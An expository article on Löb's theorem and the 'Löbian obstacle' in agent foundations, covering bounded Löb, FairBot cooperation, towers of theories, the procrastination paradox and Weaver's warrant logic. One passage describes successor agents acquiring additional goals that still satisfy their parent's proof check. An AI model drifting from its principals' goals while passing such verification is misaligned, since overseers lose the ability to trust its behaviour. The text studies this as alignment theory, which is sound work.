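In 2024 Janis Bailitis published a machine-checked proof, also called *Löb's Theorem*, in the proof assistant Isabelle. It proves the theorem for a theory of finite sets instead of PA and follows nearly the same steps as the table. The main proof takes fewer than sixty lines because Lawrence Paulson had already formalised Gödel's two theorems in Isabelle, including the diagonal lemma and the facts behind the three conditions.

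### The paradox and the theorem

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". We first assume that the sentence is true. Then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. So far we have shown only that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

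Löb gives this paradox at the end of his paper, with an arbitrary sentence A instead of Santa Claus. He remarks that, unlike the liar paradox, it does not use the word "not", so it can be used to test for inconsistency in formal systems with no negation symbol.

L uses "provable" in place of "true", so from the supposition that L is provable, T can derive only that φ is provable (line 6). In ordinary language, we pass freely from "it is true that Santa Claus exists" to "Santa Claus exists". The corresponding step in T, from □φ to φ, requires a proof of □φ → φ. A consistent T has no such proof if it refutes φ, so the paradox does not arise. If we added □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, with □ referring to the enlarged theory, the same argument would show that this theory proves every sentence.

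Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let φ be ⊥. The assumption □⊥ → ⊥ is then Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥.

We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let U be the theory T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. Then U proves ¬□φ, which formalizes "T does not prove φ". T fails to prove φ exactly when U is consistent. U can prove this equivalence, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

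### What the theorem leaves open

Löb's theorem does not prevent T from relying on a particular proof. For each number n, T proves

if n is the code of a proof of φ, then φ.

For each number n, T proves "if n is the code of a proof of φ, then φ". If n is the code of such a proof, then T proves φ, and the implication follows. If it is not, T can prove that by checking n, and the implication holds because its condition is false. But T cannot prove the general statement "if some number is the code of a proof of φ, then φ" unless it proves φ. An agent can therefore accept a successor's proof once it has seen it, but may be unable to approve in advance whatever proofs the successor will find.

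A stronger theory can prove the soundness schema for a weaker one. Let T⁺ be T with □ₜφ → φ added as an axiom for every φ. If T is sound, so is T⁺. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because □ₜ refers to proofs in T, and the theorem limits what T⁺ can prove about proofs in T⁺. Set theory similarly proves that PA is sound.

For any finite list of PA's axioms, PA proves every instance of the soundness schema for the theory that has only those axioms. Each proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so one of these results covers it. But PA cannot combine them into a single result about all of its own proofs, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove every sentence.

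### Whether limited computing power removes the limit

No real agent can search through infinitely many proofs. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. For each k and φ, T does prove □ₖφ → φ. If φ has such a short proof, T proves φ. If it has none, T proves that no text of up to k characters is a proof of φ, since there are only finitely many to check. An agent with a fixed limit on proof length can therefore prove that it may trust its own proofs, but that proof may be much longer than the limit.

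A bounded version of Gödel's sentence shows why. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in T of at most m characters". If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and T would have proved a falsehood. So if T is sound, the sentence is true. T can prove it by checking every text of at most m characters, but any proof of it in T must be longer than m characters.

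*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives the known bounds on the length of consistency proofs, which go back to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. Let Con(m) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction within m symbols. For some fixed ε > 0, any proof of Con(m) in T needs at least about m^ε symbols. T also has proofs of Con(m) whose length is at most polynomial in m. These proofs use a definition of truth for a limited class of sentences, which Tarski's theorem allows.

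Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If T proved Con(m) for all m in one general proof, we could get each case by writing the number m into it, which would add only about log m symbols. For large m, this is far fewer than the m^ε that the bound requires. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether T can prove Con(m) within about m symbols, that is, whether a reasoner with a given limit on proof length can establish its own consistency up to that limit without exceeding it.

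The obstacle returns in full if we want a guarantee for every limit at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a statement p(k) about a number k, such as the behaviour of a program that searches for proofs of up to k characters. Let f(k) be the length of proof allowed for p(k). Critch's theorem is:

if T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then there is a threshold above which T proves p(k) for all k at once.

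If p(k) is the same sentence φ for every k, and f grows without limit, this is just Löb's original theorem.

The argument follows the same steps as before but tracks the length of each proof. D2 adds a constant number of characters. For D1 and D3, Critch introduces a function E that bounds how many characters T needs to verify a proof. If φ has a proof of n characters, T can prove □ₙφ in at most E(n) characters, and T can prove this fact about itself. The sentence L becomes a statement L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Here g(k) must be much larger than log k, and E(g(k)) must be much smaller than f(k).

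A proof of L(k) with g(k) characters then gives a proof of p(k) short enough for the assumption to apply. As in the original argument, T proves that L(k) holds for all large k, and this single proof has a fixed length. Writing a particular k into it adds only about log k characters, so the resulting proof of L(k) fits within g(k) characters, as the last step requires.

Critch assumes that T can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols and use abbreviations in proofs. Binary notation satisfies the second assumption, but PA's usual notation needs k strokes to write k. The remaining assumption concerns E, which Critch estimates is linear for practical proof systems, so verifying a proof inside T takes at most a constant multiple of the proof's length. If E is linear, it is enough for f(k) to grow faster than log k. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative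 and uncooperative institution designs*, assume a linear E from the start.

Critch's statement of the theorem omits a necessary condition, that T can prove that f grows fast enough. Let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If T is consistent, f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, because if p(k) is false, the allowed length is 0 and no proof is that short. Without the extra condition, T would then prove p(k) for all large k, and therefore its own consistency. For simple functions such as f(k) = k, T can easily prove that f grows fast enough. Levine lists establishing this "internal domination" for a specific proof system as an open problem.

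Duclaux and colleagues prove that a polynomial E of degree 16 is enough, which replaces the assumption that E is linear. They work in PA with two extra constants for the actions in a game, measure the length of a proof by counting all its symbols, and do not use abbreviations. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formalisation, about 159,000 lines, and the proof assistant Lean checked every theorem.

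The weaker bound suffices because L(k) involves only very short proofs. If the allowed length f(k) is k and g(k) = (log₂ k)², then g(k)¹⁶ = (log₂ k)³², which stays below k once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This upper bound leaves out the constants, and the real threshold may be far smaller. Levine lists how long the proofs have to be as another open problem.

### Two programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help agents that reason about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher score whatever the other player does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent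 will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other when k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. To see why they cooperate, let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. T can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k from the code alone, because FairBot cooperates if it finds the proof. By the bounded theorem, T proves p(k) for all large k, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. If T is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

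The same reasoning can lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program that seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When two copies play each other with a large enough k, the bounded theorem implies that each finds such a proof, so both defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when FairBot plays this program with the same limit, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

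## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it hinders the agent in the register example, which must approve a successor without knowing what that successor will write. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

### The derivation in the register world

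Call the first agent the parent. It accepts proofs in T, and its successor would accept proofs in T′. As before, Good(b) means that writing the pair b leaves the registers with sum 8 and product 12. To justify building the successor, the parent needs T to prove each of these lines:

1. For every pair b, if the successor writes b, then T′ proves Good(b).
2. For every pair b, if T′ proves Good(b), then Good(b).
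3. For every pair b, if the successor writes b, then Good(b).
4. Building the successor leads to a payoff of at least 0.

The parent gets line 1 by reading the successor's code. Lines 1 and 2 give line 3. Line 4 follows because a successor that writes nothing leaves the payoff at 0.

Now suppose that T′ is T. If T proved line 2, which covers every pair, it would also prove "if Good(3, 5) is provable in T, then Good(3, 5)". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Good(3, 5), and therefore 3 × 5 = 12. So a consistent T cannot prove line 2. The parent does not build the successor, although anyone who trusts T can see that the successor would do no harm.

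In this small world, the missing premise is equivalent to the consistency of T, written Con(T). If Good(b) is false, T can refute it by arithmetic, so a proof of Good(b) would make T inconsistent. Line 2 therefore follows from Con(T). Line 2 also implies Con(T), because T refutes Good(3, 5), and line 2 then rules out a proof of it.

If the parent's approval has to hold whatever the successor's suggester proposes, the parent cannot avoid line 2. For every proof in T, some possible suggester submits that proof, so a guarantee that covers all suggesters also covers all proofs of Good(b), and that guarantee is line 2.

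Fallenstein and Soares derive the obstacle for agents that compare expected utilities. Let a be the action of building a successor that follows the policy π′. They assume that T proves

EU(o, a) = P(∗) · EU∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over the observations o′ the successor might make. P(∗) is the probability that the successor stops behaving as its code specifies, perhaps because something damages the machine, and EU∗ is the expected utility in that case. A further assumption is that T proves the successor's fallback policy to be at least as good as the parent's. The parent then only has to prove that the successor never chooses anything worse than its own fallback. That proof again requires the step from "provable" to "true".

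If T could take this step for its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. In the register world, T would prove that writing 3 and 5, for a payoff of −1000, is at least as good as leaving the registers alone, for a payoff of 0.

The obstacle also appears in a very simple setting. *Working through a small tiling result*, a May 2025 post, describes a program that is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. A program is good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with it accepts the chocolate. The obvious design accepts chocolate and any successor that it can prove good. To accept itself, it would have to prove that every provably good program is good. Applied to a program that refuses chocolate, this result would let the design's theory prove its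 own consistency.

### What the missing trust costs

In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, agents 0, 1, 2, ... act in turn, all using PA. Each can quit, explode or continue. Quitting has a payoff of 0 and exploding has a payoff of −10. If agent n continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus the payoff from the next agent's choice. If every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2.

Each agent goes through a list of actions and payoffs, from highest payoff to lowest, and takes the first action that PA proves will pay at least the listed amount. Suppose the next agent's list starts with exploding for more than −10. If PA is consistent, PA cannot prove that exploding pays that much, so the next agent moves on to other options. If PA were inconsistent, the next agent would find a proof immediately and explode. The current agent cannot rule this out using PA. If its own list includes a payoff of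 0, it quits, even though the next agent would not in fact explode.

The outcome depends on the order of the search. Suppose instead that each agent n first checks whether continuing yields some amount below 2¹⁻ⁿ, the total it would get if everyone continued. If PA proves that all the agents continue, each agent's first check succeeds, so they all continue. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they all continue. The agents trust each other for the same reason the FairBots do. But this trust disappears if an agent has to consider exploding first, and the post concludes that such arguments are not a robust basis for trusting successors.

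*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes research on the obstacle as a search for agents that can reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

### A tower of theories

A parent that uses T⁺, which is T plus T's soundness schema, can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T⁺. Adding T⁺'s soundness schema lets the parent approve a successor that uses T⁺, but still not one that uses the parent's new theory.

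Repeating the step gives a tower of theories. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ consist of Tₖ and, for every formula φ(n), the axiom

for all n, if φ(n) is provable in Tₖ, then φ(n).

These axioms apply to all numbers n at once, just as line 2 applied to all pairs. If PA is sound, so is every theory in the tower. A statement of consistency at each level would be enough for the register world, and for any goal of the form "nothing bad ever happens", provided a program can check each moment for something bad. The tower uses soundness because consistency is not enough to trust a proof that a job will eventually get done.

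A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares, who build their tower on standard set theory instead of PA, point out that such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀. The tower has no lower theory for the next successor to use.

An earlier post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, turns this countdown into a game. A player starts with a score of 1, and in each round an opponent presents a program. The player can stop and keep the score, self-destruct and lose it, or double it and let the program make the next decision. A program is safe if no chain of such handovers starting with it ends in self-destruction. The program AI(n) searches a huge but fixed number of theorems of Tₙ for one stating that the new program is safe. If it finds one, it doubles the score and hands control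 to the new program. Otherwise, it stops.

AI(7) accepts AI(6), because T₇ proves that whatever T₆ proves safe is safe. If the opponent presents the programs in descending order, the score doubles seven times, to 128. AI(0) can still accept a program that always stops at once, but it cannot use this argument to accept another program of its own kind, because the sequence has no theory below T₀.

An agent that starts at a higher level can go through more rewrites, but the sequence still ends. Let level ω be the theory that contains the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but not one at level ω, because that would require it to prove its own theory sound. It therefore has to choose a finite level for its successor. If it chooses level one million, the successor can rewrite itself a million times.

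We can continue the tower with levels ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. These labels are called ordinals. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent's line of successors must end, however high the agent starts.

### What each step down loses

The successors also become weaker at mathematics. Goodstein sequences illustrate this. To form one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

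The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41 and 60. This sequence keeps growing for a very long time, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base in each number with ω, which gives a descending sequence of ordinals, so the Goodstein sequence ends for the same reason as the agent's line of successors.

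PA proves that, for every starting number n, PA has a proof that the sequence from n reaches 0. T₁ has an axiom that lets it infer the conclusions of these proofs, so T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this statement if PA is consistent. An agent that steps down from T₁ to T₀ therefore loses the theorem. A tower that starts from set theory keeps this theorem at every level, because set theory proves it, but loses other theorems.

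At every step down, the successor loses the ability to prove that a certain program halts. Consider a program that takes a number n and looks through the first n texts for proofs in Tₖ that other programs halt. It then runs all the programs it finds and stops once they have all stopped. Tₖ₊₁ proves that this program halts for every n, because it proves Tₖ sound. Tₖ cannot prove this, since it would then also prove its own consistency. A successor at level k may therefore reject a plan that depends on this program finishing, even though its parent could have approved it.

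### Three principles that conflict

The derivation assumes three principles, and dropping any one of them removes the obstacle. The first, the Vingean principle, is that the parent does not foresee its successor's exact actions. The second is that successors resemble their parents, as tiling requires. The third, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the naturalistic principle, is that the parent judges a change to itself as it judges any other action.

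Without the Vingean principle, the parent could run the successor's suggester in advance, see that it proposes 2 and 6, and check the sum and product, but it would then have done the successor's work. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone, which engineers could verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war and is valuable partly for its unexpected strategies.

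A comment on the post about the doubling game roughly estimates how small a successor must be for its parent to approve it by checking every combination of sensor readings, actions and states of the world. Twenty on/off sensors already allow about a million readings, so the successor generally has to be logarithmically small relative to the number of cases the parent can consider. The parent in the derivation therefore reasons about "every pair b" rather than a particular pair that the successor will write.

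If successors need not resemble their parents, the parent can build a simple device that adds and multiplies the proposed numbers before writing them. PA easily proves this device safe, because the device tests Good(b) directly instead of relying on a proof. The method works only for goals that a calculation can check in advance, and the device cannot approve further successors by reasoning about them.

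*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another kind of successor, an assistant that proves theorems but may not act. The parent then has to accept only particular conclusions, rather than vouch in advance for every judgement a second agent might make. For a machine that edits its own code, this could mean restricting which parts it may rewrite. If the assistant supplies full proofs, an ordinary verifier can check them, but every decision then has to wait for the parent.

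Giving up the naturalistic principle allows a rule with separate conditions for external and internal actions:

- the agent may act on the outside world if it can prove that the action achieves the goal;
- the agent may change itself if it can prove that, afterwards, it will take only actions that it can prove satisfy this same rule.

The rule refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. To approve a rewrite, the parent needs to prove only the equivalent of line 1, that the successor will act on proofs of the right kind. It does not have to prove that the successor's theorems are true, so Löb's theorem does not block the approval.

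The difficulty is deciding where the agent ends and the world begins. Installing a new processor changes both. If the rule forbids some internal change, the agent might build an external machine that makes the change. If the agent builds a copy of itself from separate parts, that copy is an external object, so the more lenient condition does not apply to it, even though it runs the same code.

Yudkowsky raised this last problem in the discussion of the doubling game, where several participants had proposed solutions based on quining. In one, a program accepts the next program only if it can prove that the two are equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that every quining approach he and Herreshoff had considered treated self-modification differently from actions on the environment. He also thought that many systems could trust a successor whose exact strategy they knew in advance, but that this would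 violate the Vingean principle.

Another participant answered with a version of the game in which each new program arrives encrypted and later programs have more time to decrypt what they receive. The quining solution still works even though the first program cannot compute what most of its successors will do, which is a good reply to the objection that quining requires foresight. However, a program that accepts only equivalents of itself can approve a faster or shorter version, but never one that makes better decisions.

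### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for four things. One is indefinite tiling, which the tower of theories cannot provide because its countdown ends.

Another requirement is that an agent's general beliefs be coherent. If the agent can prove that it has a proof of φ(n) for every number n, it should also believe that φ(n) holds for every n. PA fails this requirement when φ(n) is "the Goodstein sequence starting at n reaches zero". No consistent theory T with enough arithmetic can meet it in full. Let φ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in T". T can prove that it has a proof of φ(n) for every n, because if n is not such a code, T can show that by checking it, and if n is such a code, T proves everything, including φ(n). The requirement would then make T prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A solution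 can therefore satisfy the requirement only for a limited class of statements.

They also ask for reflective trust, the ability of an agent to rely on conclusions it will reach later. The agenda describes the desired inference as one from the similarity between parent and successor: "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well." Fallenstein and Soares find that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine lacks this trust whether or not it rewrites itself, since it cannot prove its own theory consistent. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot support such trust for every statement, so this requirement also needs a weaker form.

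Finally, the agent should trust its own kind of reasoning equally when another machine does it. Suppose a computer searches for proofs in T and reports a useful lemma, and the agent has checked that the computer works correctly. The agent can conclude that the lemma has a proof in T, but not that the lemma is true. It could search for the proof itself, but that might take as long as the original search. If it had found the same proof with its own verifier, it would have used the lemma immediately. *Paradoxes of rational agency* treats this as an easier problem than approving a successor, because it involves only one conclusion.

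### Successors with additional goals

Even if an agent could meet these requirements, its successors might acquire additional goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that this would not violate the proof that licensed them. The parent's criterion requires only that each action lead to the parent's goal or to a harmless default.

In the register world, a successor might also prefer the larger number to come first. It would write 6 and 2, and the parent's proof would still hold. Its own successor could add a preference about how much electricity to use, and later ones could add more, with a valid proof at every step. Some additional goals would make the original one impossible to achieve. A successor that requires two odd numbers will find no pair with sum 8 and product 12, so it will leave the registers untouched forever. The payoff is 0, which satisfies the criterion, although the parent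 could have had 20.

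## Self-trust written in by self-referential definition, and the procrastination paradox

A line of successors built on the tower of theories has to end, because each theory proves only the lower ones sound. The diagonal lemma lets a definition refer to the thing it defines, so perhaps we can instead write the missing trust into the agent's rule of action or into its theory.

### A rule that counts its own provability

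In the register world, let Safe(a) mean that action a leads to a payoff of at least 0. So far the agent has taken an action a only if T proves Safe(a). We now use the diagonal lemma to define a broader property, OK, for which T proves

OK(a) ↔ (Safe(a) or □OK(a)),

and we let the agent take any action a for which T proves OK(a).

This seems to remove the obstacle. Suppose the successor follows the same rule. The parent can see from the code that if the successor takes an action a, then OK(a) is provable. The second half of the definition then gives OK(a), so the parent doesn't need to assume that T is sound.

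Unfortunately, the second half also gives T the implication □OK(a) → OK(a) for every action a. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so T proves OK(a) for every action, and the agent is allowed to write 3 and 5. T remains consistent. It refutes Safe(a) for the action of writing 3 and 5, which leaves OK(a) equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence. OK(a) is therefore true, but its truth does not depend on the registers.

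### An endless line of theories

The tower failed because it had a lowest theory. Let U₀, U₁, U₂, … be an infinite sequence of theories in which each Uₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. An agent that used U₀ could build a successor that used U₁, which could build one that used U₂, and so on without end. The recursion theorem makes this apparently circular definition legitimate. It lets us write a program that takes a number n and lists the axioms of Uₙ, which refer to whatever the same program lists for n + 1.

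In such a line, each theory proves everything the next one proves. If Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, and φ follows in Uₙ by the soundness schema. If any theory in the line proved a contradiction, U₀ would therefore prove it too. To show that some theory does prove a contradiction, let E be the statement that at least one theory in the line is consistent.

1. Each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, and therefore proves E. PA can prove this for all n at once, because the definition is the same for every n.
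2. Let V be PA with E as an extra axiom. In V we can argue that some Uₖ is consistent, by E. By step 1, Uₖ proves E, so every proof in V translates into a proof in Uₖ. V is therefore consistent too.
3. Step 2 is a proof in V that V is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, V is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes E.
4. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it refutes E as well as proving it.

All the theories in the sequence are therefore inconsistent. The argument uses only the consistency of the next theory, so weakening the soundness schema to a consistency statement would still leave the theories inconsistent. Fallenstein later found a different sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound for a restricted class of statements, and all the theories are true.

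### Proofs that a proof exists

A more modest idea is to leave T unchanged and relax what the agent accepts. The agent could write the pair b if T proves Good(b) or □ᵏGood(b) for any k ≥ 1, where □ᵏ stands for k boxes in a row. If T is sound, the longer versions are as reliable as Good(b), because if T proves □ᵏGood(b), it also proves the version with one box fewer, and we can repeat this until no boxes are left.

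With a fixed limit, the relaxed rule lets a parent approve a slightly stricter successor. Suppose the successor writes b only if T proves □⁸Good(b). The parent can then prove that if the successor writes b, □⁹Good(b) holds, so a parent that accepts nine boxes can approve this successor. But the successor can approve only an agent that accepts seven, so the limit drops with each generation in another countdown.

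The natural way to stop the countdown is to accept any number of boxes. Parent and successor then follow the same rule, but the parent can no longer apply it, because the rule requires a proof of □ᵏGood(b) for a particular k. For a pair b that the successor writes, the parent can prove only that □ᵏGood(b) holds for some k.

We could extend the rule again by letting both agents also act on proofs of Q(b), the statement "there is a k such that □ᵏGood(b)". The successor may now write b because T proves Q(b), so the parent knows □Q(b) and needs Q(b). A theory can prove that some k exists without proving □ᵏGood(b) for any particular k, and the step from □Q(b) to Q(b) is again an instance of the soundness schema. If T could take this step for every b, then by Löb's theorem it would prove Q(3, 5). No sound theory proves Q(3, 5), which is the claim that 3 × 5 = 12 is true, or provable, or provably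 provable, and so on.

### The agent that never presses the button

The most direct construction gives a theory T its own soundness schema as axioms. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and note that the diagonal lemma lets a theory have axioms about its own proofs. A parent that uses such a theory can approve a successor that uses the same one. But by Löb's theorem the theory proves every sentence, so the parent can also approve anything else.

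A theorem about inconsistency does not identify which plausible thought leads the agent astray, so Fallenstein and Soares describe a case in which the agent reasons sensibly at each step and still makes a terrible decision. They call it the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky had written a technical report of that name, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists among the results of a December 2013 workshop.

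The agent's payoff is 1 if someone ever presses a certain button, no matter when, and 0 otherwise. The agent always makes the same observation and has two actions, to press or to wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Its fallback is to press. As before, the suggester may propose another action if it can prove in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback.

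Write EU(press) and EU(wait) for the expected utilities of the two actions. Pressing achieves the goal, so EU(press) = 1. Let s be the action that the agent will take at the next step. Waiting now is worth whatever that action is worth, so EU(wait) = EU(s). The suggester proposes to wait and submits this proof:

1. At the next step, the agent either takes the fallback action, in which case s is "press", or it acts on a valid proof in T that EU(s) ≥ EU(press). This follows from the code.
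2. If s is "press", then EU(s) = EU(press).
3. If T proves EU(s) ≥ EU(press), then EU(s) ≥ EU(press). This follows from the soundness schema for T.
4. In both cases EU(s) ≥ EU(press), so EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

The verifier accepts the proof, so the agent waits. At each later step, the same suggester makes the same proposal with the same proof, so the agent waits forever and the button is never pressed.

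Only step 3 uses self-trust, and it needs the schema only for the statement "EU(wait) ≥ EU(press)". A comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this reasoning to an induction with no base case. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and no agent in the sequence has to press. The equation EU(wait) = EU(s) has the same defect. If the agent always waits, it reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true whether waiting is worth 0 or 1.

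An agent that uses plain ZFC has no axiom to justify step 3, so the verifier rejects the proof and the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

If the suggester ever supplied a valid proof, in a consistent theory, that waiting is as good as pressing, the agent would wait at every step. The theory could prove this from the code, and so could prove that waiting is worth 0, which contradicts the first proof. Therefore no consistent theory of this strength can lead the agent into the paradox. The statement "waiting is as good as pressing" behaves much like Gödel's sentence G, because it is true exactly as long as the suggester does not supply a proof of it. An agent that presses at every opportunity could wait one step without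 harm, but if it acted on that fact, the fact would no longer be true.

The lack of trust helps here only because pressing is the fallback. In the register world, the fallback is to do nothing, so an agent that cannot trust its successor forgoes a payoff of 20.

### Separate theories, deadlines and discounts

The paradox can arise even when the theories are consistent. Suppose a different agent acts at each step, and agent n uses its own theory, which contains the soundness schema for the theory of agent n + 1. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button. Agent n reasons that agent n + 1 will either press or wait, and that it will wait only if it has proved that a later agent will press. Since agent n accepts what agent n + 1 proves, it concludes that a later agent will press, so it waits, as does every other agent.

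All these theories prove that someone will press the button, but nobody does, so they are all unsound. They may still be consistent, because what has happened up to any finite time never contradicts the claim that someone will eventually press the button. The repaired sequence of theories avoids this case because each theory proves the next one sound only for claims that something holds at every moment, such as "the agent never destroys the world", and not for claims that something will eventually happen.

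Some participants in the Alignment Forum discussion doubted that the paradox matters. One of them could not see how agents in real life would keep passing a task on forever, and thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems when so many methods of reasoning fail on them. A finite universe has a last agent, which cannot leave the task to anyone else. The first agent could also build in a countdown that limits how often its successors may delegate.

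A deadline protects agents whose theories are consistent but unsound. If the button must be pressed by step 1000, running the agents' code for 1000 steps settles whether anyone presses it in time, and the theory can prove the result of that run. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that someone presses the button in time if no one does. But a deadline does not help a theory that contains its own soundness schema, because that theory also proves 3 × 5 = 12. The register example involves only one decision, so the failure there does not come from postponement.

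Discounting is another remedy. If pressing at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, an agent that waits once can get at most 0.9, compared with 1 for pressing now, so a consistent theory cannot prove that waiting is as good. Fallenstein proposed the general condition that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to utility. A participant in the same discussion questioned whether we want all goals to satisfy this condition, and asked whether a flourishing civilisation that dies out after some finite time, however long, could be almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. For anyone who thinks it could not, discounting changes the goal without fixing the agent's reasoning about the original one.

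According to the reply, the paradox is hard because agents that press the button are easy to build, but the known ones do not trust their successors. The post then shows that some probabilistic systems do trust their successors but also procrastinate.

### Warrant in place of truth

The constructions so far are meant to let the agent infer φ from "φ is provable". In Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the agent draws the weaker conclusion that φ is assertible, or warranted. This means that φ has a perfect rational justification, which is a proof in the informal sense and need not belong to any particular formal system.

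In MIRI's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver explains the purpose with the example of a spaceship. An agent may build the ship only if it proves that the ship won't blow up. It writes a program that finds a proof, but it cannot use the result until it has checked the proof itself, just like the agent that receives a lemma from another computer.

We could also let the agent act on "there is a proof that the ship is safe." But suppose it proves that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem at the time of the interview) is true, and that there is a proof of the ship's safety if the hypothesis is false. Then either the ship is safe or its safety is provable. Either would permit the agent to build, but it cannot prove either one separately.

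Write Wφ for "φ is warranted". Weaver's main axioms are these:

- **Capture.** φ → Wφ. If φ holds, then φ is warranted. He reads the logic constructively, so that to assert φ is to have a proof of it, and anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one.
- **Distribution.** W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
- **Generalisation.** If φ(n) is warranted for every n, then so is "for all n, φ(n)".

He leaves out the converse of capture, Wφ → φ, because accepting it means accepting all justifications as sound at once, including any that rely on it. He also drops the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for statements that contain W, but keeps it for ordinary arithmetic.

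The liar paradox shows why both omissions matter. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬WL, "this sentence is not warranted". If L holds, then WL holds by capture, but so does ¬WL, which is a contradiction. This proves ¬L. If we also had WL → L, then ¬L would give us ¬WL, which is equivalent to L, and the theory would be inconsistent. Adding excluded middle instead would be less harmful but still unacceptable, because the theory would prove that a contradiction is warranted. If WL holds, then L is warranted, and ¬L is warranted by capture, so a contradiction is warranted too. If ¬WL holds, then L holds, which we have refuted.

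To build his theory, Weaver takes a base theory S, such as PA, and adds the axioms for W and one further axiom, which states that all the other axioms are warranted. The further axiom is itself warranted, by capture. The theory can then go through any proof line by line and show that each line is warranted, because the rules of inference preserve warrant. It therefore proves, as a single statement,

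for every φ, if φ is provable in this theory, then Wφ.

This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory cannot derive φ from Wφ. It proves that its own consistency is warranted without proving that it is consistent.

Weaver then changes the agent's rule of action by adding what he calls the box rule: whenever φ permits an action, so does Wφ. The agent can now build the spaceship as soon as its program reports a proof. The Riemann hypothesis case also works, since "the ship is safe" implies (by capture) that its safety is warranted, and "its safety is provable" implies the same (by the theorem above). And if the agent proves that every φ(n) is provable, it can conclude that "for all n, φ(n)" is warranted and act on that. This is a usable substitute for the coherence that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

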